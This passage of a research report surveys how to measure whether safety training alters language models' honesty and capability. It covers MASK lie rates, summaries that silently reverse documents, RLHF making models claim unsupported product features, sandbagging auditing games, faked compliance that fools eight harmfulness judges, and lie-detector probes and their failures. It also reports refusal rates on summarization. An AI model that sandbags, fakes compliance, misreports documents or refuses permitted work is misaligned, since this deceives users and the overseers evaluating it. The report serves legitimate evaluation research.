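A test of honesty must first establish what the model believes and then check whether it said something else, whereas a mathematics test needs only an answer key. Ideally, a developer would run the honesty test on two copies of one checkpoint, one trained with the safety data and one without. None of the experiments below does exactly that. The closest one measures how faithfully a model reports documents, not whether it lies. Others measure truthfulness, but after training that had little to do with safety.

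### Counting lies with MASK

MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its neutral answers, contains 1,500 examples. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 and kept 500 private to check whether later models did well only on the public ones. Each example starts from a fact that anyone can look up, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. People wrote the pressure prompts. Some ask for an invented statistic or a piece of disinformation, and others press the model to repeat a falsehood it has already told. The writers avoided presenting supposed new evidence, because it might change what the model believes.

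A second model reads each reply and records the answer, such as yes, no or a number. A program then compares the answers and sorts the example into a category.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The same | Honest |
| Consistent | Different | Lie |
| Consistent | No clear answer | Evasive |
| Inconsistent, or the model doesn't know | Any | No belief |

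The second model applies a strict standard, counting "some people say" as no clear answer and "all scientific evidence indicates" as a definite claim.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, the newest from early 2025. They list lie rates for ten of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least (26.6% of examples) and Grok 2 most (63.0%), while GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. No model in their main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46% of examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded or lacked a consistent belief in at least 27%.

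These comparisons are between finished models, so they can't show what safety training did to any of them. Ren and colleagues infer from the weak honesty of large models that fine-tuning and design choices matter more for honesty than what a model learns in pre-training. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways. A developer could get much better evidence by running MASK on its own checkpoints, provided it dealt with some problems in the test's method of counting lies.

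### Evasion, unstable beliefs and role-play

As noted earlier, a model can raise its MASK honesty score (one minus the share of lies) by evading more. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 examples before and after safety training and gets these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 400 | 200 |
| Lie | 400 | 300 |
| Evasive | 100 | 350 |
| No belief | 100 | 150 |
| Honesty score | 60% | 70% |
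| Lies as a share of honest answers and lies | 50% | 60% |

The honesty score rises by 10 points, although the model now gives half as many honest answers and lies more often when it commits to an answer. The last row can mislead too, because the model may have started evading mainly on questions it used to answer honestly, which would raise the share of lies without any new lies. If the developer published all four counts, readers could see whether this had happened.

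Unstable beliefs affect the comparison between small and large models in the same way. Ren and colleagues found that larger models answered the neutral questions more consistently. By MASK's definition, a small model that contradicts itself on half the facts can't lie about that half, which raises its honesty score. This could explain part of the finding that honesty falls with scale. In a separate analysis of whether models that value honesty lie less, Ren and colleagues excluded the examples where a model had no consistent belief, which removes this effect.

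Role-play is harder to deal with. Lying requires intending to make somebody believe a falsehood, and MASK doesn't test for this intention in each example. Ren and colleagues instead chose situations that imply it, such as writing a press statement, and left out silly or obviously fictional ones. But many prompts still give the model a role, and a critic could say that a model writing a false press statement for an imaginary company is writing fiction rather than lying.

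After each of GPT-4o's replies, Ren and colleagues took the model out of its role and asked about what it had said. Its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classed as honest or as lies. This makes it unlikely that most of the lies were mistakes or confusion, since the model could identify the false statements afterward. It is weaker evidence against role-play, because a model playing a role could also say afterward that its statements were false.

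The score also depends on instructions. When Ren and colleagues added a system prompt asking for honest and truthful answers, the honesty of two Llama 2 models improved by 12.2% and 8.8%.

The second model also makes mistakes. On 150 examples that Ren and colleagues labelled by hand, the automatic result matched their label 86.4% of the time. These errors matter less if they affect both versions of a model equally, but safety training often makes replies longer and more qualified, which may make them harder to classify.

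*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) reports MASK results for seven small open models, with a different model as judge, and warns that the results may be sensitive to the judge and its instructions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.8% for honesty. If this were one minus the share of lies, the model would have lied in 79% of examples, far more than Grok 2, so the two studies may not have scored honesty in the same way. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use the same judge and formula for both tests. Góral and colleagues also raised Llama's score to 38.0% by adjusting its internal activations, without further training. This suggests that the model often had the correct answer available when it gave a false one, though only someone with access to the weights could repeat the experiment.

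### How models report claims they reject

Zahraei and colleagues come closer to a before-and-after experiment on safety training. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large research study. The documents in a pair differ only in the claim. In one pair, the first document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, which reduces the risk of sudden death, and the second concludes that they should sleep on their stomachs. The model has to summarize each document in one sentence.

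A faithful summary of the second document reports its conclusion about sleeping on the stomach. It may add a separate note that the conclusion is wrong. The main measure is

gap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees with the claim − share when it disagrees.

Of the 940 pairs, 386 concern safety topics (misinformation about health and science, and prejudice against social groups). There are 248 on mathematics and harmless facts, and 306 on contested questions in politics, history and science, on which a model should have no firm belief. Zahraei and colleagues chose the claims themselves instead of first asking each model what it believed, as is done in MASK. This shortcut is reasonable for claims such as a flat Earth, and the contested questions provide a check on it. The gap on those questions stayed within 5 points of zero for almost every model, as expected.

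Across all topics, the 22 checkpoints had gaps ranging from 3.8 percentage points (a version of Tulu-3 8B that had gone through SFT without safety data) to 32.3 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Every checkpoint summarized at least 94% of the agreeable documents faithfully, so the models could do the task. Even the smallest gap was statistically significant in the paired test described earlier. The Tulu checkpoint was faithful only to the document it agreed with in 70 pairs and only to the one it disagreed with in 35, a split that would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

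Zahraei and colleagues could follow the gap through training for two families of open models. The last column shows the finished models, after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

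The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models, which is strong evidence that preference training made them worse at summarizing documents they disagreed with. The result doesn't hold for every task. When Zahraei and colleagues asked a question about each document instead of requesting a summary, Tulu-3 8B's gap fell from 26.3 points after SFT to 23.2 after DPO, while Tulu-3 70B's still grew from 13.0 to 35.1. The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of dishonesty either. An experiment on faked compliance, described in the next section, found no significant difference between SFT and DPO checkpoints.

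Zahraei and colleagues also sorted the unfaithful summaries by type. A model might hedge by writing that a study "claims" what the document says it proved. It might call the claim false, or refuse to write a summary. The most misleading type is a silent reversal, in which the summary attributes the opposite conclusion to the document. Given a document that said nuclear radiation always kills immediately at any dose, GPT-4o wrote that the study had found evidence refuting this. The prompt had told it to report only what the document stated.

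According to Zahraei and colleagues, DPO shifts the main type of failure from hedging to silent reversal. In Tulu-3 70B, over all topics, hedging affected 3.5% of summaries of disagreeable documents after SFT and 3.6% after DPO, while silent reversal rose from 2.8% to 23.9%. On safety topics, there was little hedging even after SFT. DPO increased the number of unfaithful summaries on these topics from 35 to 246, but silent reversals already accounted for most of them after SFT (about 24) and still did after DPO (about 181).

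### What changed when the safety data were removed

A DPO stage trains for many things besides safety, so its effect on the gap isn't necessarily an effect of safety training. To isolate the effect of safety training, Zahraei and colleagues ran the experiment mentioned in the first section, which trains models with and without safety data. They started from Llama 3.1 8B and used Tulu 3's public data and methods. Another language model checked the training examples for safety behaviour in the replies, including refusals, warnings, disclaimers and careful rewording. For the models without safety data, they kept only the examples it confidently judged free of such behaviour. They then repeated some of these at random so that both sets of models trained for equally long.

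| | SFT, with safety data | SFT, without | DPO, with safety data | DPO, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on safety topics | 17.1 | 14.9 | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Gap on mathematics and harmless facts | 10.0 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Gap on contested questions | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| Gap on all topics | 9.7 | 8.7 | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| Safety score | 88.2 | 49.6 | 80.1 | 48.4 |
| Capability score | 67.4 | 59.5 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

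Removing the safety data clearly made the models less safe, so the intervention worked. It also narrowed the gap on safety topics by 2.2 points after SFT and 7.5 points after DPO. The SFT change amounts to eight or nine documents out of 386 and could easily be chance. The DPO change amounts to about 29 documents, which is better evidence of a real effect, but Zahraei and colleagues trained only one copy of each kind, and a second pair might have differed by more or less.

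Even if the 7.5 points are entirely real, most of the gap on safety topics remained. DPO widened it by 23.3 points when the training included safety data and by 18.0 points when it didn't. Training on preference data with almost no refusals or warnings can evidently still lead a model to override documents about vaccines or prejudice. Zahraei and colleagues call safety data a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but their figures better support calling it a contributing cause.

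A released pair of models provides a second, rougher comparison. Tulu-3 8B had a gap of 10.8 points on safety topics after ordinary SFT, compared with 8.5 for the version without safety data, a difference almost the same as in the new experiment. The effect looked much larger when the models had to reason before summarizing, with an overall gap of 19.1 points with safety data and 12.5 without. It almost disappeared when Zahraei and colleagues dropped the generic instruction "You are a helpful assistant", which changed the gaps to 17.5 and 17.1. The larger effect is therefore weak evidence about what training did, since it depends on a small detail of the prompt.

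Without the safety data, capability scores fell by 7.9 points after SFT and 5.2 after DPO, whereas a safety tax would have made them rise. This doesn't prove that safety data make models more capable. The broad filter may have removed many useful answers that included a warning, and repeating the remaining examples made the training data less varied. In the Tulu 3 developers' own test, described earlier, most skills changed little.

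If safety data explain only part of DPO's effect, the rest presumably comes from what the other preference pairs reward. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that these pairs penalize faithful summaries of false or harmful claims. To test this, they scored prepared summaries with Tulu 3's reward model. It gave the faithful summary the higher score in 97.4% of comparisons on contested questions, 78.6% on safety topics, and only 23.1% on harmless factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. When they used summaries that models had written, faithful ones on safety topics no longer scored higher, perhaps because the unfaithful ones were better written.

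Zahraei and colleagues also reran DPO on Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 preference pairs that explicitly favoured faithful summaries. The gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 after ordinary DPO and 6.3 before any DPO, so the content of the preference pairs strongly affects it. They didn't measure the new model's safety or capability, so the retraining may have reduced either.

### How much of the gap is dishonesty

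The gap counts an open refusal the same as any other unfaithful summary. A model that openly refuses to summarize a document is unhelpful, but it doesn't deceive the reader about the document's contents. Counting refusals separately changes the ranking of models considerably. The last two columns give the percentage of disagreeable documents on safety topics that each model silently reversed or refused to summarize.

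| Model | Gap on all topics | Silently reversed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 1.3 | 46.6 |
| Tulu-3 70B after DPO | 31.2 | 46.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.1 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.5 | 14.5 | 1.3 |

Claude Sonnet has the largest gap of the four models and by far the fewest silent reversals. Refusals make up about 80% of its failures on safety topics. Across all topics, it refused to summarize 19.4% of the disagreeable documents. If refusals didn't count as unfaithful, its gap would fall from 32.3 to about 13 points, well below GPT-4o's. Zahraei and colleagues publish the full breakdown and warn that a single rate would hide these differences, but they still describe the most capable models as the least faithful.

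Some of the other failures are also fairly open. When Claude Sonnet had to reason first, it faithfully summarized only 10.3% of the disagreeable documents and 42.4% of the agreeable ones. It often told the reader that the document was fabricated or imitated real research. By the rules of the experiment, that is a poor summary, but the claim was correct because Zahraei and colleagues had made the studies up, and a careful human assistant who noticed this might have said the same.

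Silent reversals are the best candidates for dishonesty, but they could also be misreadings. A model that has seen thousands of studies rejecting a claim might expect another and miss that this document says the opposite. To tell the two apart, a tester can explicitly instruct the model to report only what the document states. With this instruction, GPT-4o's share of faithful summaries of disagreeable documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 83.2% to 97.0%. The models could evidently read the documents but had not just been reporting what they said.

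The instruction helped Tulu-3 70B less (65.2% to 78.5%) and made the finished version of Tulu-3 8B worse (73.2% to 68.0%). Misreading is therefore harder to rule out in the Tulu-3 family, which supplies most of the evidence about training. The instruction also made Gemma 3 12B worse, but for a different reason. Gemma had often reported a prejudiced claim and added a note that the claim was wrong, which counts as faithful. Because the instruction also banned such notes, faithful summaries of documents about social bias fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

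All these figures rely on a language model to label the summaries. Zahraei and colleagues compared its labels with those of five people on 100 summaries, and for every summary, a majority of the five agreed with the model about whether the summary was faithful. This supports the labels, but all 100 summaries came from one model, so the check doesn't show how accurate the labels are for models that write differently.

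The documents were also unusually authoritative. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation, they found only two silent reversals in 4,592 responses. The models were still unfaithful to between 37% and 46% of the posts when asked for a plain summary, but mostly because they hedged. The study had no matching posts that the models agreed with, so nobody can calculate a gap for these posts. The high rates of silent reversal on the authoritative documents are therefore a poor guide to what chatbot users would encounter.

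The experiment can't show how training affected Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and other closed models, because outsiders have no earlier checkpoints to compare. Repeating the test later would also be difficult, because Zahraei and colleagues requested the models by names that don't identify an exact version and kept no record of which version answered.

### Training models to please people

Two other studies found that models became much less truthful after RLHF, but in both studies the training rewarded something other than safety.

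*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In the experiment, the model runs an imaginary shop, and a customer who can see only the prices asks for a product with a particular feature, such as 5G. The model is told that the cheapest product has the feature, is told that it doesn't, or is given no information either way.

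| What the model knew about the product | Said it had the feature, before RLHF | Said it had the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the model had no information, it admitted this 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% afterward. With 1,200 scenarios in each row and five rounds of testing, the differences are far too large to be due to chance. They are also unusually easy to interpret, because the researchers controlled what information the model had. The bottom row is the closest to lying, since the model contradicted a fact in its instructions. In the middle row, the model made a claim without evidence. MASK would probably not count this as a lie, because the model may have had no belief to contradict.

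Liang and colleagues argue that the model still knew the truth but had stopped being committed to reporting it. To support this, they estimate its belief from the probability it gives to the first token of a multiple-choice answer. They then calculate a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. A model that promises the feature whatever it believes scores close to 1. A model that always says what it believes scores close to 0, but so does one that always says the opposite, so the sign of r is needed to tell honesty from systematic lying.

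Someone who sees only text therefore can't repeat this part of the study. With access to both versions of the model, they could still reproduce the figures in the table, because those come from comparing the model's replies with facts that the researchers supplied. That comparison doesn't require token probabilities, although a second model would still have to classify the claims.

Liang and colleagues also report that RLHF increased subtler forms of misleading speech. One is paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. MASK doesn't detect paltering because it counts only explicit falsehoods. But these subtler forms are hard to measure. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify them, their answers agreed little more than chance would predict (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is full agreement).

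In the second study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to decide whether each of a model's answers was correct. After RLHF, the models' answers convinced people more often but were no more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and about 18 points on programming problems. A company that relied on these ratings would have concluded that the models had improved.

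Wen and colleagues' result shows that before-and-after tests can mislead when they rely on human ratings, because the same training can make answers less reliable and their ratings higher. Answers that happened to look convincing earned more reward, so training made them more common, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone.

Both studies support the conclusion that RLHF can make a model less truthful when people reward answers for pleasing or convincing them, but neither shows how safety data affect honesty. The GPT-4o sycophancy episode, covered in a later section, raised the same concern about a product used by millions of people. There is no obvious reason why training a model to refuse requests for bomb instructions would make it invent product features. A safety reward could still cause a related problem if it favoured comforting or uncontroversial answers over accurate ones.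 To find out, a study would have to vary that reward separately.

### Confidence and accuracy

A model can also mislead by sounding too sure. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report compared the model's calibration on part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before and after post-training. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before and 7.4 after.

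This is one of the clearest before-and-after results from a commercial model, but it is from 2023, it concerns token probabilities rather than text, and the post-training taught GPT-4 to be helpful as well as safe. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that when models trained with RLHF were asked to state their confidence in words or numbers, the stated confidence was often better calibrated than the token probabilities. Some of the information that seemed lost from the probabilities was therefore still available in the text.

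On SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 test of short factual questions, GPT-4o and o1-preview both overstated how likely they were to be right, though less than the smaller models in the same families. OpenAI tested only finished models, so these results don't show whether post-training made them more overconfident. A developer could find out by asking its earlier and later checkpoints the same questions and comparing each one's stated confidence with its accuracy.

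## How output-only tests perform when the truth is known

A test for hidden ability or dishonesty can fail by missing a model that has the problem or by flagging one that doesn't. Researchers can't count these errors with an ordinary chatbot, because they don't know whether it has the problem. They therefore build models whose true state they know, usually by training or instructing some of them to underperform or lie, and see whether testers can identify those models. Text alone can't rule out a perfect imitation of a weaker model, but these trials show how well output-only tests work on the imperfect imitations that people have built.

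### An auditing game

In 2025, Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, set two teams against each other. One team prepared five models and a set of tests in reasoning, programming, science, computer security and tic-tac-toe. Two of the models were sandbaggers and three were benign. Each sandbagger scored at least 10 points higher on some test when the prompt contained a secret trigger, which proved that it normally hid an ability. Some models of both kinds had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, so that testers couldn't treat every oddity as a sign of sandbagging.

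The other team had to find the sandbagging models. In the first round, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's activations. In the second round, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table gives the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | True state | After round one | After round two |
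|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the security test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The testers judged one model correctly in the first round and two in the second. After the first round, they wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be deployed. They may have reported more confidence than they had, because the rules required at least 90% confidence on both sandbaggers to win. Even so, they accused every benign model in that round.

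Yew was a copy of a small public model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The testers expected more from a model of its apparent size and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious, even though they had the same small model as a benign reference. People who expect a safety-trained chatbot to be as capable as its predecessor could misread ordinary mistakes in the same way.

An automated reviewer of transcripts made a similar error about Baobab. It flagged the model's 49.9% accuracy on the science test as possibly deliberate because the score was so close to 50%. Prompting misled the testers even more. They tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, expecting a sandbagger to improve more than a benign model. But benign models often improved just as much, and different models responded to different prompts.

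Output-only methods did better in a practice round with simpler models. The testers caught one of the two sandbaggers from its transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the benign models. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't reliably escape detection without specific training, though they offer no firm assurance. The main game therefore probably understates how well output-only methods would detect ability that safety training has hidden by accident.

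Probes would have helped the testers more than the transcripts did. The probes pointed to deception in Cedar on many tests, but double negatives also triggered them in Baobab, and the testers didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Fine-tuning worked best. Training either sandbagger on a single correct example from a test fully restored the ability it had hidden on that test, though the researchers established this for Oak only after the game because the testers had run out of time. But the same kind of training raised Baobab's science score by 10 points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that bringing out a model's full ability may be more practical than detecting whether it was hiding any. That approach suits a before-and-after comparison of capability, which needs each version's best score.

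Taylor and colleagues did not allow any benign model in the game to score more than 5 points below the model it came from on the game's tests, because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability rather than learned to hide it. The game therefore included no model that safety training, or any other training, had badly damaged, and nobody knows whether the testers would have mistaken one for a sandbagger. Ten models, counting the practice round, and one team of testers are also too few to estimate general error rates.

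### Traces of withholding in the answers

Some output-only methods have worked in easier trials. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave three small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options (A to J). He told the models either to answer honestly or to underperform. He also repeated every question with the options rotated, so the correct answer moved to a different letter.

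Only one of the models, Llama-3 8B, clearly followed the instruction to underperform. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and it chose option E 51.2% of the time. After the rotation, it still chose E 49.9% of the time, although the content of that option had changed in every question. Cacioli measures how evenly a model spreads its answers with

evenness = −(p_A ln p_A + … + p_J ln p_J) / ln 10,

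where p_A is the share of answers that are A, and so on. The result is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always picks the same one. It was 0.97 when Llama answered honestly and 0.68 when it underperformed.

Choosing one letter unusually often doesn't by itself show that a model is hiding knowledge, since a model that had forgotten the material might also guess E. But Llama's accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was E. If it had ignored the content of the options, this figure would have been about 50%, the rate at which it chose E overall. It apparently still recognized some of the correct answers. A tester looking only for scores below chance would have missed this, because Llama's score of 21.7% was well above the 10% expected from guessing.

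Cacioli's main test, chosen before he collected the data, was stricter. It required the model to pick the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions. The model did so on 37.3%, which he reports as ambiguous. The pattern comes from one small model following an explicit instruction, and Cacioli notes that other unusual prompts might produce it without any sandbagging. A model that chose plausible wrong answers instead of a favourite letter would not show this pattern.

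*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes asking each question in several ways. The idea is that a model that can't answer gets confused in much the same way each time, while one that is pretending makes a new choice about how to fail, and these choices don't match. The method converts the replies to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how far apart they are. It needs no training examples of sandbagging, and the paper reports that it picked up a signal where other output-only methods failed, both in models instructed to sandbag and in models fine-tuned to do so.

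I doubt that real inability is always so consistent. Smaller models contradicted themselves more often on MASK's neutral questions. If safety training had partly erased a model's knowledge of some facts, its answers might also change whenever a question was reworded. Testing the method on models with damaged knowledge, as well as on models that never had it, would show how serious this problem is.

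Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, show how easily a test can overstate a detector's accuracy. They trained a classifier to tell deceptive text from honest text. It caught 89% of sandbagging cases when the sandbagging and honest replies came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model. The classifier had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. Two versions of a chatbot also write differently, so a detector like this could label the safety-trained version deceptive because of its style.

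Lin and colleagues found a related problem when a trusted model rated how suspicious each answer looked. Wrong answers tended to get higher ratings (the correlation between correctness and suspicion was −0.66), so such a judge would tend to mistake a real loss of ability for sandbagging.

Their consistency check did better, catching 67% of sandbagging cases and raising false alarms on 5% of honest ones. How useful it is depends on how common sandbagging is. If 100 of 1,000 cases involved sandbagging, the check would catch 67 of them and raise 45 false alarms, so about 60% of its alarms would be right. If only 10 cases involved sandbagging, it would catch about 7 and raise about 50 false alarms, so about 12% would be right.

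### Faked compliance

A model can also mislead a tester by pretending to comply with a harmful request. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) tested more than 80 models on harmful requests, giving them three options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving an answer that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws that made it useless. The prompt included arguments for each option and an instruction to reason before choosing.

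Many models often faked compliance, but others, such as GPT-5 and Kimi-K2, almost never did. The rate varied even within model families, with Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 faking much more than Grok 3. More capable models weren't reliably more likely to fake, and the rate of faking was unrelated to how often a model lied on MASK. How often a model lies in one setting can therefore be a poor guide to its honesty in another.

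Panfilov and colleagues also looked for a cause in training by comparing public SFT and DPO checkpoints of Tulu 3 and MiroThinker. The SFT checkpoints faked slightly more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is evidence against DPO as the main cause in those two families. The comparison does little to test the effect of safety data, because Tulu 3 already includes such data in its SFT stage.

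Panfilov and colleagues instructed models to fake answers, then tested the answers on eight automated judges that researchers use to decide whether a reply is harmful. The faked answers fooled all eight, including two designed to separate willingness to comply from the quality of the answer. More capable models produced more convincing fakes. An output-only safety test could therefore mistake a faked answer for a safety failure, while an expert who noticed the errors might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

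To show that a wrong answer is deliberate, researchers need a question whose correct answer they know. Panfilov and colleagues used mathematics problems in two versions, one about a harmless subject and one about a subject that sounded harmful. They selected problems that a model could solve in the harmless version, then told the model to deceive anyone who asked for something harmful. If it then got the same mathematics wrong in the harmful-sounding version, they could be fairly sure that it was deceiving rather than making a mistake.

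Probes separated these deceptive answers from correct ones well in large models and badly in small ones. The F1 score combines the share of deceptive answers that a probe flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The probe scored 96.0% on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and 8.0% on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Probes flagged more than 99% of the faked answers that three 32-billion-parameter models gave to actual harmful requests, and less than 5% of ordinary answers to harmless requests.

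Panfilov and colleagues then shifted QwQ's activations along the probe's direction. Shifting them one way lowered the share of deceptive mathematics answers to 5%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 96%. The direction evidently influences deception and doesn't just correlate with it.

GPT-5 had no access to activations, but when it read the models' written reasoning together with their answers, it detected deception about as well as the probes did (an average F1 score of 47.0%, compared with 49.2%). The models often wrote down their intention to deceive. A tester who can see only text could use this method if the provider shows the full reasoning, but it would fail if a model didn't write down its real reasons. Probes also gave no useful signal on models whose written reasoning was unfaithful.

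### When the known truth is uncertain

Trials of lie detectors depend on knowing when the model is lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying if it still believes the sky is blue. But it might have come to believe the new claim, or have learned to repeat it without any belief about the sky's color. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of models built for such research and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

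Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed a belief that their answers denied. One model believed that the user was a woman and used feminine French word forms when translating her sentences, but said it had no information about her gender when she asked. Another deliberately underperformed at mathematics in English but not in other languages. To check that these beliefs were more than memorized phrases, Cooney and colleagues tested the models on tasks unlike the training tasks. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics model reasoned about underperforming.

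They tested lie detectors on these models and on ordinary models told to lie about trivia they could answer correctly. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Detector | What it reads | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | Token probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 |
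| Existing deception probe | Activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| New probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | Activations | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained lies. This score overstates the detector's ability, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence.

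The new probe's decline is a particular problem for before-and-after comparisons. It still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when models followed written instructions to hide the user's gender, but did worse when they had been trained to do so. Fine-tuning itself seems to have made the lies harder to detect. If a probe flagged fewer lies after safety fine-tuning, the model might have become more honest, or the training might have changed the signs of lying in ways the probe misses.

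Detectors also transfer poorly between kinds of lie. In research on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, models were fine-tuned to say whether they had lied. Models trained on half of the kinds of lie ranked a lie as more likely to be dishonest than an honest answer about 95% of the time for those kinds, but only 70% to 75% for the others. Access to a model's internals provides more evidence than its text, but doesn't make lie detection reliable. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, all five probes gave significantly reversed readings on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

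### Whether a lost score comes back

Claims about ability are easier to test because a tester can try to recover the lost performance. If a better prompt, a few examples or a little more training restores the model's score on harmless tasks, the model probably never lost the ability.

Research on continual learning, where a model learns tasks in sequence, suggests that apparent losses are often of this kind. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge from "task alignment", their term for applying that knowledge to a given task, not for following safety norms. They found that the first steps of training on a new task can disrupt task alignment and lower scores on older tasks even though the knowledge survives. Keeping the lower layers fixed during the new training greatly reduced the damage.

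*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that a different prompt or brief practice on a few old examples can undo some losses. Safety fine-tuning is also further training on new material, so some of the safety tax may be spurious forgetting. Huang and colleagues' model, which lost nearly half its mathematics score after training on short refusals, would be a good test case. If a few worked problems restored most of the score, the refusal training is unlikely to have erased the model's mathematical ability.

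The models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) were known to have an ability but performed well only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. Lower-quality demonstrations recovered less of it.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) extended this work by adding models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Prompting could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered them from these models. An output-only tester who tried every prompt on that task would have wrongly concluded that these models had lost the ability.

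Training models to stop refusing is a less dependable remedy. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had used it to recover hidden abilities, but in the auditing game it improved none of the models and made most scores worse. So if a model still scores low on mathematics after a developer removes its refusals, the developer cannot conclude that safety training destroyed its mathematical ability.

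Further training can also mislead by teaching the ability instead of revealing it. In the auditing game, tic-tac-toe scores rose to nearly 100% in most cases after training on one winning game. The opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. Training raised Oak's score on the security test by about 35 points, while Oak's secret trigger raised it by only 13. If the trigger revealed everything Oak had been hiding, most of the improvement from training came from something else.

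A control helps to separate recovery from teaching. The developer can give the older and newer versions the same extra training and calculate

extra recovery = newer version's gain − older version's gain.

Suppose the company from the start of the report trains both versions on ten worked problems that aren't in its mathematics test. If the older version goes from 80% to 81% and the newer one from 77% to 81%, the extra recovery is 3 points, which equals the original drop, so most of the ability was probably still there. If the newer version reaches only 78%, the extra recovery is zero, and a real loss becomes more likely.

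This comparison is imperfect, because the older version may have less room to improve, and a partly damaged skill may be quicker to relearn than a new one is to learn. Detecting a 3-point difference also requires the large tests described earlier. Facts give clearer evidence than skills. If practice on some forgotten capitals brings back others that weren't in the examples, the model must have retained them, since it couldn't have worked them out from the examples it saw.

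Another solution is to change the model without teaching it anything. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off selected attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. This restored some of the performance that models had suppressed on instruction, and lowered their accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points. Switching parts off can't supply missing knowledge, so the improvement is good evidence that the models already had it. But the researchers chose the heads by comparing each model's activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged, and a tester with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which answers were honest.

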